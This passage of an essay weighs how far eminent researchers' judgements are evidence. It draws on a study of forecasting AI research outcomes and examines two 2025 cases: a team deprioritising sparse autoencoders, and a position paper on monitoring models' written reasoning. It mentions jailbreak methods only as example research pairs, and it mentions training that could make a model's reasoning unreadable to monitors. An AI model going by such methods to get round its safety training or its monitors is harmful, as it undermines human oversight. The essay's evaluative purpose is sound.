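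A topic's later success is weak evidence that a senior researcher judged it well, because her arrival also brings it money, students and tools. Suppose that without her a good topic would produce useful results 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Useful results then add 0.85 to the log-odds that the topic is good. With her resources, the chances might rise to 90% and 70%, and the same results would add only 0.25. A lack of results despite those resources would be stronger evidence that the topic is bad, subtracting 1.10 instead of 0.85.

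### Are eminent researchers better judges of what will work?

How much weight a leader deserves therefore depends on how well senior researchers can predict which work will succeed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested a narrow form of this ability in AI researchers. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of making a model ignore its safety training, and asked the researchers which had performed better on a set of standard tests, as reported in the paper they came from. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper so that differences between experimental set-ups couldn't affect the result.

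Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, and assigned five to each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and a prediction was excluded if the researcher had already read both ideas.

The majority view of the five researchers was right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. With so few pairs, the true figure could be from about 34% to 64%. If five people judged independently and were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 68% of the time, so the result is hard to reconcile with even modest independent skill.

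The researchers also agreed with one another more than chance would explain. Each one's predictions matched the majority view 75% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins. The difference is small but fairly reliable. They apparently shared some ideas about what makes a method work, but those ideas didn't help on these pairs. Wen and colleagues also report that the complexity of an idea's mathematics often misled the researchers.

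The best researcher on each topic was right 60% of the time across the five topics combined. Wen and colleagues picked these researchers on the same pairs that they used to score them, so they treat this result as a ceiling on human performance. The 60% figure is not evidence that some researchers are better judges than others, because if five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will score about 69% on average.

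The researchers had between 14 and 14,378 citations, but the main results don't compare the more cited with the less cited. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope made that comparison in 2018 for a different kind of prediction. They asked about 200 academics to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment on how hard people work at a tedious task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, and neither citations nor academic rank was related to accuracy. If this holds for research topics, readers would do better to average many independent opinions than to rely on the most eminent person's.

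Past results do seem to contain information that researchers fail to use. Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the researchers' majority. That lead is small and could be luck, but the system was also right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without this training, models did about as well as chance, even with the same summaries.

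They also tested whether the system favoured famous laboratories by adding names such as Anthropic and OpenAI to the descriptions of the losing ideas. This barely affected its accuracy. They did not run the same test on the researchers, which would have shown directly whether a famous name misleads experts predicting a result.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards and uses them to train much smaller models. It describes such outcomes as very hard to predict, but also says that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work. The Wen experiment found little sign of such intuitions, but it may have been too hard a test. Its pairs were a difficult subset, and nine minutes with a summary is much less than a researcher would spend before committing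 a year to a project.

Choosing a topic is also different from predicting which of two methods will win. A senior researcher may be poor at guessing benchmark scores and still know which problems will matter in five years. The closest evidence on choosing topics comes from the prizes that Jin and colleagues studied. Even if the prize committees only predicted which topics would grow and did not cause the growth, they were right about 60% of the time, which is a weight of 0.41. The prizes are evidence only about growth, and a topic can grow without being valuable.

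If a reader knows only that a researcher is eminent, 60% seems a more reasonable guess than 90% for how often she is right about new topics. Her opinion may still deserve more weight on a particular topic if she has evidence that others lack, such as results from inside a laboratory.

### Checking a real endorsement

These considerations apply to two events in 2025. In March, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, and in July about 40 researchers signed the position paper on monitoring written reasoning.

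| Question to ask | Nanda's team | Position paper |
|---|---|---|
| What did the choice cost? | Part of an investment in the method and its tools | Little for most signatories |
| Were they promoting their own work? | No, they gave up some of it, though they later promoted a new approach of their own | Partly, since some signatories' laboratories had already published on the topic |
| How many separate judgements were there? | One team's | Probably far fewer than 40 |
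| Can others check the evidence? | Yes, the team published the comparison | Partly, through published experiments on current models |

The decision by Nanda's team to move away from sparse autoencoders is good evidence about that method, because the team criticised it despite having reasons to defend it. But the team did not abandon sparse autoencoders completely, so the decision may not have required much confidence. The decision is weaker evidence for pragmatic interpretability, which the team promoted afterwards, because there the team was recommending its own work.

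If the 40 signatories of the position paper had each formed their opinion independently, with a 60% chance of being right, the odds in favour of their view would be about 11 million to one. But they came from a small number of organisations, and many of them know one another. If they form eight groups whose errors correlate at 0.5, the formula for correlated errors gives about 1.8 independent opinions, and the odds fall to about two to one. This is a rough estimate, because the formula strictly applies to averages, not votes, and the number of groups and the correlation are guesses.

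The signatures might be stronger evidence than this because the companies compete with one another, and rivals who agree are more likely to be right than allies who agree. But most of them gave up little by signing. It would be better evidence than another forty signatures if one of the companies gave up a more capable model because its training would have made the written reasoning unreadable.
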